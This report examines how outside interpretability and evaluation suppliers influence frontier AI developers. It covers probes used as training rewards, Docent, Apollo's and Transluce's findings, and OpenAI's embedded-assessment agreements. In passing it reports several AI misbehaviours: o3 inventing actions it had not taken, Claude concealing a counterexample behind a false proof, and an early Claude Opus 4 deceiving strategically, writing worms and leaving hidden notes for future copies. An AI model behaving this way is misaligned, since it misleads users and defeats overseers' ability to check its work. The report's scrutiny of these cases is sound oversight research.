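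A probe can also be very accurate and still make a bad reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. At first they rewarded only correct answers, and a probe for correctness became more accurate. Given a right and a wrong solution, it scored the right one higher 98% of the time, up from 91%. But when they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The collapse was easy to see because Countdown has an exact answer, whereas a developer using a probe for honesty might see only that the score had gone up.

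### Researching the method and selling it

Some of Goodfire's critics do not object to the research. One commenter told Nanda that he had misunderstood the complaint, which was that Goodfire planned to help frontier developers train on internals for pay. On this view, researchers should find out whether probes still work after such training before anyone sells the method to a developer.

Nanda said he would be surprised if that were the plan, because it seemed a bad one. He said Goodfire would have only about five possible customers. He thought the hard part would be making the method work on a developer's own models and software, which Goodfire could not do from outside. A developer would therefore not pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the method, and he guessed it would pay at most $25 million. McGrath gave critics similar reasons in February, saying that frontier developers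 were unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers. But he declined to rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and because an alignment technique that proved safe would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered.

Critics wondered where else Goodfire would find the profits to justify a valuation of more than $1 billion. Balsam answers that Goodfire works with companies in fields such as finance and the life sciences, often adapting open models for them. It also sells guardrails that read activations while a model runs, so making models unreadable would destroy part of its business. This gives Goodfire only a limited incentive to keep models readable, because a probe that failed on one customer's model could still work on everyone else's.

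The two disputes are also hard to separate in practice. Nanda was reassured by how awkward it would be to use model internals in a frontier developer's training software. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward, he conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most. A third argued that developers adopt useful techniques unless someone has shown that the techniques cause models to hide things. If so, a published method could reach frontier training even if Goodfire sold nothing, which makes research that measures the harm urgent.

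Nine months later, frontier developers look like more plausible customers. One critic had told McGrath that a developer would probably end up buying Goodfire, and The Information reported in November that OpenAI had explored doing so. Goodfire now works on OpenAI's training runs. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings "to make safety improvements", which could mean using a probe only to monitor a training run or making its score part of the reward. Even a probe used only for monitoring comes under some optimization pressure if researchers change the training each time it detects a fault and stop when it no longer does. This pressure is far weaker than that from a reward applied to every answer, and people have a chance to investigate whether the fault is gone or the probe has stopped detecting it.

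## Do frontier developers use outside tools and change course because of them?

Frontier developers use outside tools, and Anthropic has confirmed one case in some detail. There is much less evidence that any developer has trained or released a model differently because of a supplier. The table applies the four tests of influence to the best-documented cases. It leaves out Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which is too recent to judge.

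| Case | Did the developer use the work? | Did findings reach decision-makers? | Did a decision change? | Did the supplier publish something unwelcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's test of OpenAI's o3 | No evidence | Probably | No evidence | Yes |
| Docent in the training of Claude 4 | Yes | Probably | No direct evidence | No, Anthropic published the faults itself |
| Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | It confirmed what Anthropic had seen | Anthropic published the finding |
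| Transluce's neuron descriptions in an Anthropic study | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | Does not apply |

### Transluce's test of o3

OpenAI gave Transluce access to a version of its reasoning model o3 before the April 2025 release. Transluce found that the model persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken. In one conversation, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer, although it had no such computer. A false claim like this is worse than an ordinary mistake because a user who believes it has less reason to check the numbers.

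Transluce published the finding on the day OpenAI released o3, and TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered it. Transluce says its report got more views on social media than the official o3 release. OpenAI's staff almost certainly saw the report, but it came too late to affect the release.

An earlier report might not have delayed the release either, because the finding had little to do with OpenAI's formal criteria for dangerous models. In o3's system card, the report on the model's abilities, tests and risks published with it, OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group checked whether o3 reached a "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and decided that it did not. Falsely claiming to have a laptop would not bring a model closer to any of these thresholds, so Transluce's finding could be correct and still give the group no reason to delay o3.

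OpenAI later worked on a related problem. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. As background, it mentions research "by OpenAI and others" showing that models can be dishonest. That is too general to count as credit to Transluce, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want honest models.

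Researchers could run the same prompts on the version of o3 that Transluce tested, the released o3 and later models to see whether invented actions became rarer. A decline wouldn't show that Transluce's test led to it, because only OpenAI's staff know what they changed in training and why.

Transluce reports that small, specialised models found jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics in every frontier system it tested, but its account doesn't mention whether any developer fixed them.

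### Docent and Claude 4

Transluce says in its funding appeal that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, its software for searching agent transcripts. That count may include organisations that only tried it briefly. The appeal names eleven users, three of which are developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines. It does not name OpenAI. The other eight are mostly safety organisations and universities, along with the investment firm Bridgewater.

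Anthropic's use of outside tools is the easiest to confirm. In the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic says it used Docent and its own tool, Clio, to review samples of the model's behaviour from various stages of training. It found reward hacking and impossible exercises that it had set by accident.

One such exercise asked Claude to prove, in a language that lets a computer check every step, that for all real numbers x, y and z

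6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z) × (x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²))).

This is false, because if all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0. Claude found this counterexample in its reasoning and wrote that it should be honest about it, but then justified submitting a plausible-looking proof that didn't mention the problem. A score would have recorded an ordinary failure, but someone who read the transcript could see that the exercise was broken and that Claude had hidden the counterexample.

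This is good evidence that Anthropic used Docent, and the findings presumably reached people who could act on them, since Anthropic tested the model continually during training. Transluce says in its documentation that Docent "helped align Claude 4" and links to the system card, but Anthropic credits Docent only with helping to reveal problems. Anthropic also reports Docent's findings together with Clio's, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have missed with Clio alone.

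Anthropic is more specific about another of its own tools, an AI agent that plays a human user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The agent followed 207 written instructions, such as tempting the model to evade its safeguards, and held 414 conversations with the final Claude Opus 4. During training, Anthropic had already used a small number of prompts derived from the agent's work to reduce faults it saw in early versions. The tool therefore changed how Anthropic trained the model, but it did not come from an outside supplier.

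The best-confirmed case of an interpretability supplier helping a frontier developer involves Docent, which analyzes only transcripts, not the model's internals. Anthropic wrote that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 left out most of the interpretability tools it expected to matter in future audits.

In a second example, Transluce's documentation says Docent helped debug a regression between two "Codex checkpoints". This refers to Transluce's own study of GPT-5.1 Codex's lower score on Terminal-Bench, though the wording could suggest work inside OpenAI. The study shows that Docent can find a fault in OpenAI's models, but not that OpenAI used Docent.

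The evidence for Google DeepMind comes mainly from Transluce's list. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, endorsed Transluce's appeal, calling Docent "influential" and saying it was valuable for people to analyse more transcripts. He did not say that his own team used Docent.

Docent may have more effect through other organisations. Transluce says Docent is integrated with SWE-bench, a popular test of whether agents can fix real software faults. If Docent leads a benchmark's maintainers to repair a broken task, every developer's scores may change, even if the developer has never heard of Docent. Transluce also lists as users METR and Apollo Research, which both assess frontier models. A developer could change a model because of something METR found with Docent, without knowing that METR had used it.

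### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

The Claude 4 system card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Anthropic had contracted Apollo to test the model for sabotage and deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo still thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

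Anthropic did not release that version, but trained the model further and released a later one. It is unclear how much Apollo's findings influenced this decision, because Anthropic says they largely matched what its own staff had already observed. The staff attributed most of the behaviour to the model being too willing to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a company using Claude gives it at the start of a conversation. The staff found that they had accidentally trained the model without the only dataset that contained examples of harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes.

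If Anthropic would have done all this anyway, Apollo only confirmed the decision. Confirmation can still be useful, because an independent team might have found something different, but it is weaker evidence of influence than the advice alone suggests.

Anthropic also had reservations about the tests, because most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used unconvincing company names such as "SocialMedia Co." It still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final version, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the problem was now roughly in line with other released models. Apollo objected to the early version, but readers can't tell whether it would have objected to the released one.

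A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cites a study on training models not to scheme, which Apollo did with OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The citation is slight evidence of influence, but it supports the idea that an outside organization can carry lessons between developers that would not normally share their work.

### Competition from the developers' own teams

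Suppliers have to offer something that a developer's own researchers don't, and those researchers' work has recently become more like the suppliers'. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from a long-term attempt to understand models fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team looks for misaligned thinking that the model does not write down, and for the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has also helped to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems.

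Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Nanda and other colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. The team also chooses its problems based on what it is best placed to do.

These changes make it more likely that interpretability will affect how developers build models, but also that the developers' own staff will do the work. Developers with in-house teams can still hire suppliers, as OpenAI did when it brought in Goodfire. The suppliers' best opportunities may be in work that the in-house team lacks the time or a particular skill to do.

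### Anthropic's neuron study

Ideas can influence a developer even when it doesn't buy or install anything, but this influence is hard to trace. In October 2026, Goodfire's Cammarata argued that researchers could study a model's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. On 23 November, Anthropic published a two-part study that reached a similar conclusion. The timing alone doesn't establish that Goodfire changed Anthropic's mind.

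The citations give little support for this. Shone and Dunlap begin with three reasons why researchers moved away from neurons, and cite the work behind each. Cammarata co-wrote two of these papers, from 2020 and 2023, before he joined Goodfire. They are evidence for the older view, which he has since given up. The opening does not mention his October essay. Even a citation later in the study would show only that the researchers had read it, since they probably began their experiments before it came out.

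Other researchers had also been turning to neurons. Arora and colleagues, two of whom founded Transluce, had published results on neurons in January. Around the same time, Nanda praised Transluce for arguing that researchers could trace a model's calculations through neurons with "no need for fancy things like transcoders", which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's fellows could have got the idea from Transluce, Goodfire, colleagues or their own data.

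The study does clearly draw on one supplier's work, citing Choi and colleagues' 2024 research at Transluce, which produced automated descriptions of what activates each neuron. Transluce gives these descriptions away and reports more than 12,000 downloads. Shone and Dunlap use one of them to illustrate a limitation. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but the description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The researchers therefore also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, using a method developed at Anthropic.

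The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by using automated descriptions of them, so they needed no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Turning neurons up or down changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hid dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

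These results are useful, but the experiments used open-weight models, and the researchers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They do not show that Anthropic now uses neurons to analyse Claude, let alone that it trains Claude differently as a result.

Influence is easier to see when researchers state what they borrowed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens computes one at each of N positions in a large body of text and takes the average:

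J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N.

Some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into K groups, fits one Jacobian to each group, and combines them with learned weights:

J′ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K.

In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also took their way of computing the Jacobians from the R-lens, a variant that its developers had described on LessWrong, and they credit it by name. They put their demonstration on Neuronpedia, an outside group's public platform for interpretability tools. The case is small, but it shows what researchers working with a developer took from outside and how they used it.

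Suppliers also get ideas from developers. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes how Anthropic released its tools for tracing a model's calculations and spent considerable time helping other organisations use them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two nonprofit groups, EleutherAI and Decode Research, then published a joint review of the field. When researchers share this much, Goodfire and Anthropic would be expected to reach similar conclusions even if neither had persuaded the other.

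### Goodfire's other customers

Goodfire's known customers and partners are mostly not frontier developers. It has separate product lines for language models and life sciences. Besides working with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI in 2025 to apply interpretability to materials science. Rakuten was an early user of its platform, and Prime Intellect, which trains open models, uses Silico. Some of the research partners may pay Goodfire little or nothing.

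Chatbot developers such as OpenAI usually want to find a fault in a model and remove it. A biologist may instead hope that a model trained on genomes has learned a pattern nobody knew about, so an explanation of the model can be more useful than any repair to it.

These customers should make it easier for Goodfire to publish a finding that a frontier developer dislikes. In the earlier example, Fenwick earned $10 million a year, and publishing raised the chance of losing Halden by 20 percentage points. If Halden provided only 10% of that revenue and the other customers were hospitals that didn't mind the publication, the expected loss would be $0.2 million. The gain in reputation was worth $0.8 million, so Fenwick could expect to be $0.6 million better off by publishing.

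However, these customers give Goodfire little influence over frontier models. A hospital that finds a flaw in its diagnostic model has no say in how OpenAI trains its models. Goodfire can publish methods that developers copy, but it needs their permission to work on their models directly, even if its biology business is doing well.

Counting customers can also be misleading, because one large contract can bring in more money than many small ones. Goodfire could keep every hospital and laboratory it works with and still come to depend on one frontier developer for most of its income.

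## Who controls what outsiders may see and publish?

Developers control most of what outsiders may see and publish, through agreements that differ from one outsider to the next. The most detailed public examples are OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced on 16 November 2026. These agreements set up pilots of embedded assessment, which are narrower than what OpenAI had promised two months earlier.

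On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already pledged employee-level access, meaning access comparable to that of its own researchers. Taken literally, Altman's phrase means that outsiders could look through internal files, ask staff what a strange result means and read old discussions about it, as employees can.

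Ten days later, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. The document is built around safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or using it internally. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to the conditions it sets, and whether training rewards deception. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the option to request redactions.

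Under this approach, an assessor sees only what it needs to check a claim, which may be much less than an employee can see. Apollo Research proposed a similar design in September, so the idea is not just a developer's way of limiting outsiders. A definite claim gives an assessor something to refute, and a few assessors couldn't read everything inside OpenAI. But a developer that writes the claims can leave out a risk it would prefer not to discuss.

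### The four agreements

The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, many of them quoted by Mowshowitz, with the accounts of Apollo Research and Transluce.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models covertly subvert their developers' control | Monitor and debug training runs | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests |
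| Duration | Four months | Continuing collaboration | First phase covers one run | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
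| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction requests | Some findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI's general disclosure rules | One report, subject to redaction requests, with no results on internal-only models |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse what happens inside the models. The access Transluce describes is almost entirely to text, though it may use "some of" its own tools on the models, which could include the ones that read activations. If it can't use those, the public will learn about the internals of OpenAI's models mostly from what Goodfire publishes.

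METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but it is a sensible choice because the largest run is hard to dismiss as an easy case. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for, within the limits of that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

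### Choosing the people and the material

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model would want a similar check, but a developer could also use it to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports. An exclusion for "conflict of interest" would be hard to challenge because the term is vague.

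OpenAI's protocols for all four pilots also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other industries, a cooling-off period is usually a required wait before someone moves between a company and the organisation that checks it. Such a wait could reduce the conflict of interest for assessors who hope to work for the developer they are assessing, but a wait of only a few weeks would deter almost no one.

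Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is one of the better terms in the agreement, because it shows readers when OpenAI has refused a request. Suppose Fenwick, the invented supplier, asks Halden, the invented developer, for a coding agent's training records to find out why the agent lies about its tests, and Halden refuses. Readers of Fenwick's report would learn what Fenwick asked for, why it asked, and that Halden refused.

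However, Fenwick can request only what it knows about. If nobody mentions that Halden keeps a separate log of complaints from its own engineers, Fenwick won't ask for the log and Halden won't have to refuse. Assessors therefore need to talk to employees even if they already have a long list of documents.

### Talking to employees

Apollo's agreement allows it to talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR, if anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore would not be able to raise a concern privately through Apollo.

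Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such conversations help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. She suggested it would be odd for an employee to have no access to Slack and to be able to discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

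OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Von Arx's complaint, because an assessor can test a sensitive model and still not know which questions to ask about it.

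There are reasonable arguments for withholding Slack, since its messages would include personal matters, legal advice and plans for products unrelated to the assessment. OpenAI could give assessors only the channels in which staff discuss a particular training run. It could also let employees contact an assessor in confidence about safety and require approval only for other subjects.

The rule on contact is especially sensitive because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with an outside AI safety organisation. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them over the alleged sharing of confidential information with the organisation. In their letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied mishandling sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

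The outside organisation was METR. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. On 9 October it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

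Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised. Talking to METR may have been part of the researchers' job, and they may have shared something beyond what the company allowed. In that case, written rules like those in the November agreements could protect employees by making clear which conversations are permitted. But an employee who remembers the dismissals may be reluctant to be the person whose name an assessor has to pass to OpenAI.

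### What a report may leave out

Apollo cannot publish a claim based only on an employee's word. It must establish the claim independently or obtain an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. This rule is partly reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and an assessor should not present rumor as a finding. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but OpenAI still decides whether to confirm evidence against itself.

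OpenAI also has the right to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, while OpenAI receives an advance copy and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

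The rule against removing a finding just because it is unfavourable is worth having, but a developer can usually cite confidentiality instead, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. In the example, Halden can't object that Fenwick's 4% figure for false claims about tests is embarrassing, but it can say that the figure comes from confidential training records. The figure may be both embarrassing and confidential, and nobody can prove which of the two motivated the request.

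The right to explain redactions then becomes the main protection. Fenwick could write that the agent makes false claims, that Halden removed the rate, and that readers can't judge how serious the fault is without it. This would be much better than an unexplained gap, because a customer would know to ask Halden for the rate and a journalist could report that Halden had withheld it. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to its pilot.

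Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on OpenAI's internal-only models, which staff use but the public does not. It will have access to at least one of these models but cannot publish results about any of them. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for this limit, because competitors could learn from a report on an unreleased model what it can do and when to expect it. But the limit also means that a dangerous fault in such a model may never become public, even though Apollo argues for embedded assessment partly because of the risks of internal use.

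For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report covering what it had learned from all of them.

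Under METR's procedure, non-public information stayed private unless the developer approved its disclosure, while OpenAI has to ask Transluce for each removal, which gives Transluce the stronger position in that respect. But METR could publicly draw on its tests of internal models, which Transluce cannot do. METR also assessed companies as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, so it did not depend on release dates. A report of this kind can describe a general weakness without revealing every detail of a particular model.

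Developers also ask for time to fix a fault before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, because publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon. It is less convincing for a finding that attackers could not exploit, such as one about how a company trains its models. Delaying that finding for long would mainly protect the developer's reputation, and the public might not learn about the fault until the model had been replaced.

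### The Safety and Security Committee

Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may learn about an internal-only model that Transluce can't mention in public. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

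Sending Transluce's report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an advantage over sending it only to the team that trained the model. The report gives the committee a source of information other than the company's management, and the committee can act on it. According to OpenAI's 2024 *update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns.

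The committee's independence from the company is less certain. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of how OpenAI has carried out its 2025 restructuring, says that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The exceptions are Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter. The committee's members in 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, neither of whom is among the exceptions.

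The committee can still be useful despite the overlapping boards, because the company's directors have legal duties and reputations to protect, and they might take a warning about a dangerous model seriously for commercial reasons alone. But if Transluce appeals to the committee because OpenAI has redacted a damaging finding, some of the people who hear the appeal may also be responsible for the company's financial success. An appeal to someone appointed jointly by the two sides would be easier to trust.

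The public also can't see what the committee does with a report. After reading that a model is unsafe, the committee could ask for changes and delay the release, or it could do nothing. In either case, Transluce's terms would allow it to publish most of its findings on released models, but not to tell the public how the committee responded to a result about an internal model. A short public statement from the committee on whether it had acted on the assessment would help without revealing technical secrets.

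### Apollo's dispute over access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what the agreement covered. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. He also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

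The difference between full scope and initial access matters because OpenAI had described an assessment in two stages. Apollo would examine four claims, that

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Chen's answer is reasonable if OpenAI meant to start with one part of training and open up the rest later. But Apollo could not assess most of the claims if it would only ever see that first part.

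OpenAI's own announcement supports Apollo on one point. OpenAI said that even in the first stage, Apollo would have access to selected public and unreleased models, along with their checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. "Selected" could mean only a few models, but access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that list.

A simple calculation shows how much scope can affect a favourable result. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that some part of a model's training rewarded subversion. Suppose also that training has ten parts, that at most one is at fault, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If Apollo examines all ten parts with a perfect test and finds nothing, the chance falls to zero. If it examines only one and finds nothing, the chance is still

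0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

A clean result from one part reduces the estimate from 20% to about 18%, though these numbers are invented and no real test is perfect. The public might still hear that six specialists spent four months inside OpenAI and found no evidence of subversion.

Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo had too little access for the claims it was meant to assess, and less than OpenAI had announced or Altman had originally promised. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo continues her earlier criticism and doesn't represent a separate group's view. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had previously said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

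Apollo had evidently decided that a flawed pilot was better than none, provided it could describe the flaws. Meinke's statement tests whether it can, and so far Apollo has been able to complain while the work is under way. Judging by Chen's reply, OpenAI would have preferred to settle the matter privately. The talks were continuing on 5 December. If Apollo gets wider access, public criticism will have worked at least once. If it gets less, or OpenAI does not renew the arrangement, other assessors will probably be more careful about what they say.

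Mowshowitz, writing a week before this dispute, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but he thought the pilot plainly failed to meet Altman's commitment. Transluce agrees on the facts, saying its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The assessors can publish reports and explain what the company held back. An ordinary researcher at OpenAI sees more but usually can't tell the public about it. Employee-level access would therefore not be enough if it came with an employee's duty of confidentiality. A good agreement would let outsiders explore as employees do and still publish under their own names.

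### Other promises, a standard and a deadline

METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research covers work inside the company, not just a model available to customers. But it does not show that METR could see everything an Anthropic researcher could, as Anthropic's pledge implied, or that METR could publish everything it wanted. To determine that, outsiders would also need to see the terms governing METR's access and publication.

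The AEF-1 standard, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, could make such comparisons easier. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If METR did the same at Anthropic, readers could compare the two companies on access, independence and control over publication without relying on phrases such as "employee-like". A completed form would not guarantee good conditions, since an assessor can accurately record that it lacked access to something important, but it would make the omission easy to find.

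Transluce will describe how its own conditions compare with a standard it helped to write. This conflict of interest is less serious because the standard is public, so anyone can argue that its requirements are too weak. A developer's announcement that it has given "deep access" is much harder to check.

Political commitments may soon give developers another reason to let outsiders in. OpenAI says its pilots fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mowshowitz found this plausible but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

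Developers must appoint an auditor by the deadline, which is easier than agreeing on what the auditor may see. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline, so a developer could choose its auditor before it knows exactly which controls it will have to maintain. It could also choose an auditor who accepts narrow access and broad redactions, unless the standards or the contract prevent this.

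According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as an alternative. OpenAI may be right about expertise, but a government that doesn't run the tests itself could still require developers to give qualified assessors adequate access and let them publish.

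The pilots will provide little evidence in time for these decisions. Transluce's six-week pilot should end in mid-January and Apollo's four-month pilot no earlier than mid-March, so OpenAI is due to hire its auditor before either ends.

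## Do investment, fees and staff ties compromise suppliers?

Under the White House deadline, developers have a few weeks to hire auditors from a small field, and most organisations in it already have ties to at least one developer. Goodfire's ties are the most complicated because it is connected to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who owns Goodfire

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first, a $7 million seed round announced in August 2024. Menlo Ventures joined through its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. This probably didn't give Anthropic an early stake in Goodfire. When the Anthology Fund launched, The Information reported that its $100 million came from a larger fund Menlo had already raised, so the money, and presumably the shares, belonged to Menlo and its investors.

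Anthropic invested its own money in Goodfire in April 2025, as part of a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who wrote that announcement, joined Goodfire's board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the investment a bet on interpretability as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

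Press reports put Anthropic's contribution at $1 million. Neither Menlo nor Goodfire gave that figure or a valuation when they announced the round, but it is possible to estimate the size of the stake. If V is the value of the company just after the round, then

Anthropic's share = $1 million / V.

Investors in such a round typically buy between a tenth and a third of a company, so a $50 million round suggests that V was between $150 million and $500 million. In February 2026 B Capital led the next round, a Series B of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company, and the stake of any existing shareholder who bought none of them shrank to 88% of its earlier percentage. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names nine investors in this round, including Menlo but not Anthropic, and adds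 that there were others.

| Assumed value after the Series A | Share bought for $1 million | Share after the Series B | Worth in a $5 billion sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $167 million | 0.60% | 0.53% | $26 million |
| $250 million | 0.40% | 0.35% | $18 million |
| $500 million | 0.20% | 0.18% | $9 million |

If Anthropic invested $1 million, as reported, it almost certainly owns less than 1% of Goodfire, and even a very good sale of the startup would make little difference to Anthropic's finances.

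A shareholding this small normally gives its owner almost no say, but an investor can negotiate for additional rights, such as regular financial reports, an observer at board meetings, or a right to match any takeover bid. Goodfire and Anthropic have not said whether Anthropic has any of these. A right to match would matter most, because OpenAI could not then have bought Goodfire without giving Anthropic the chance to buy it instead.

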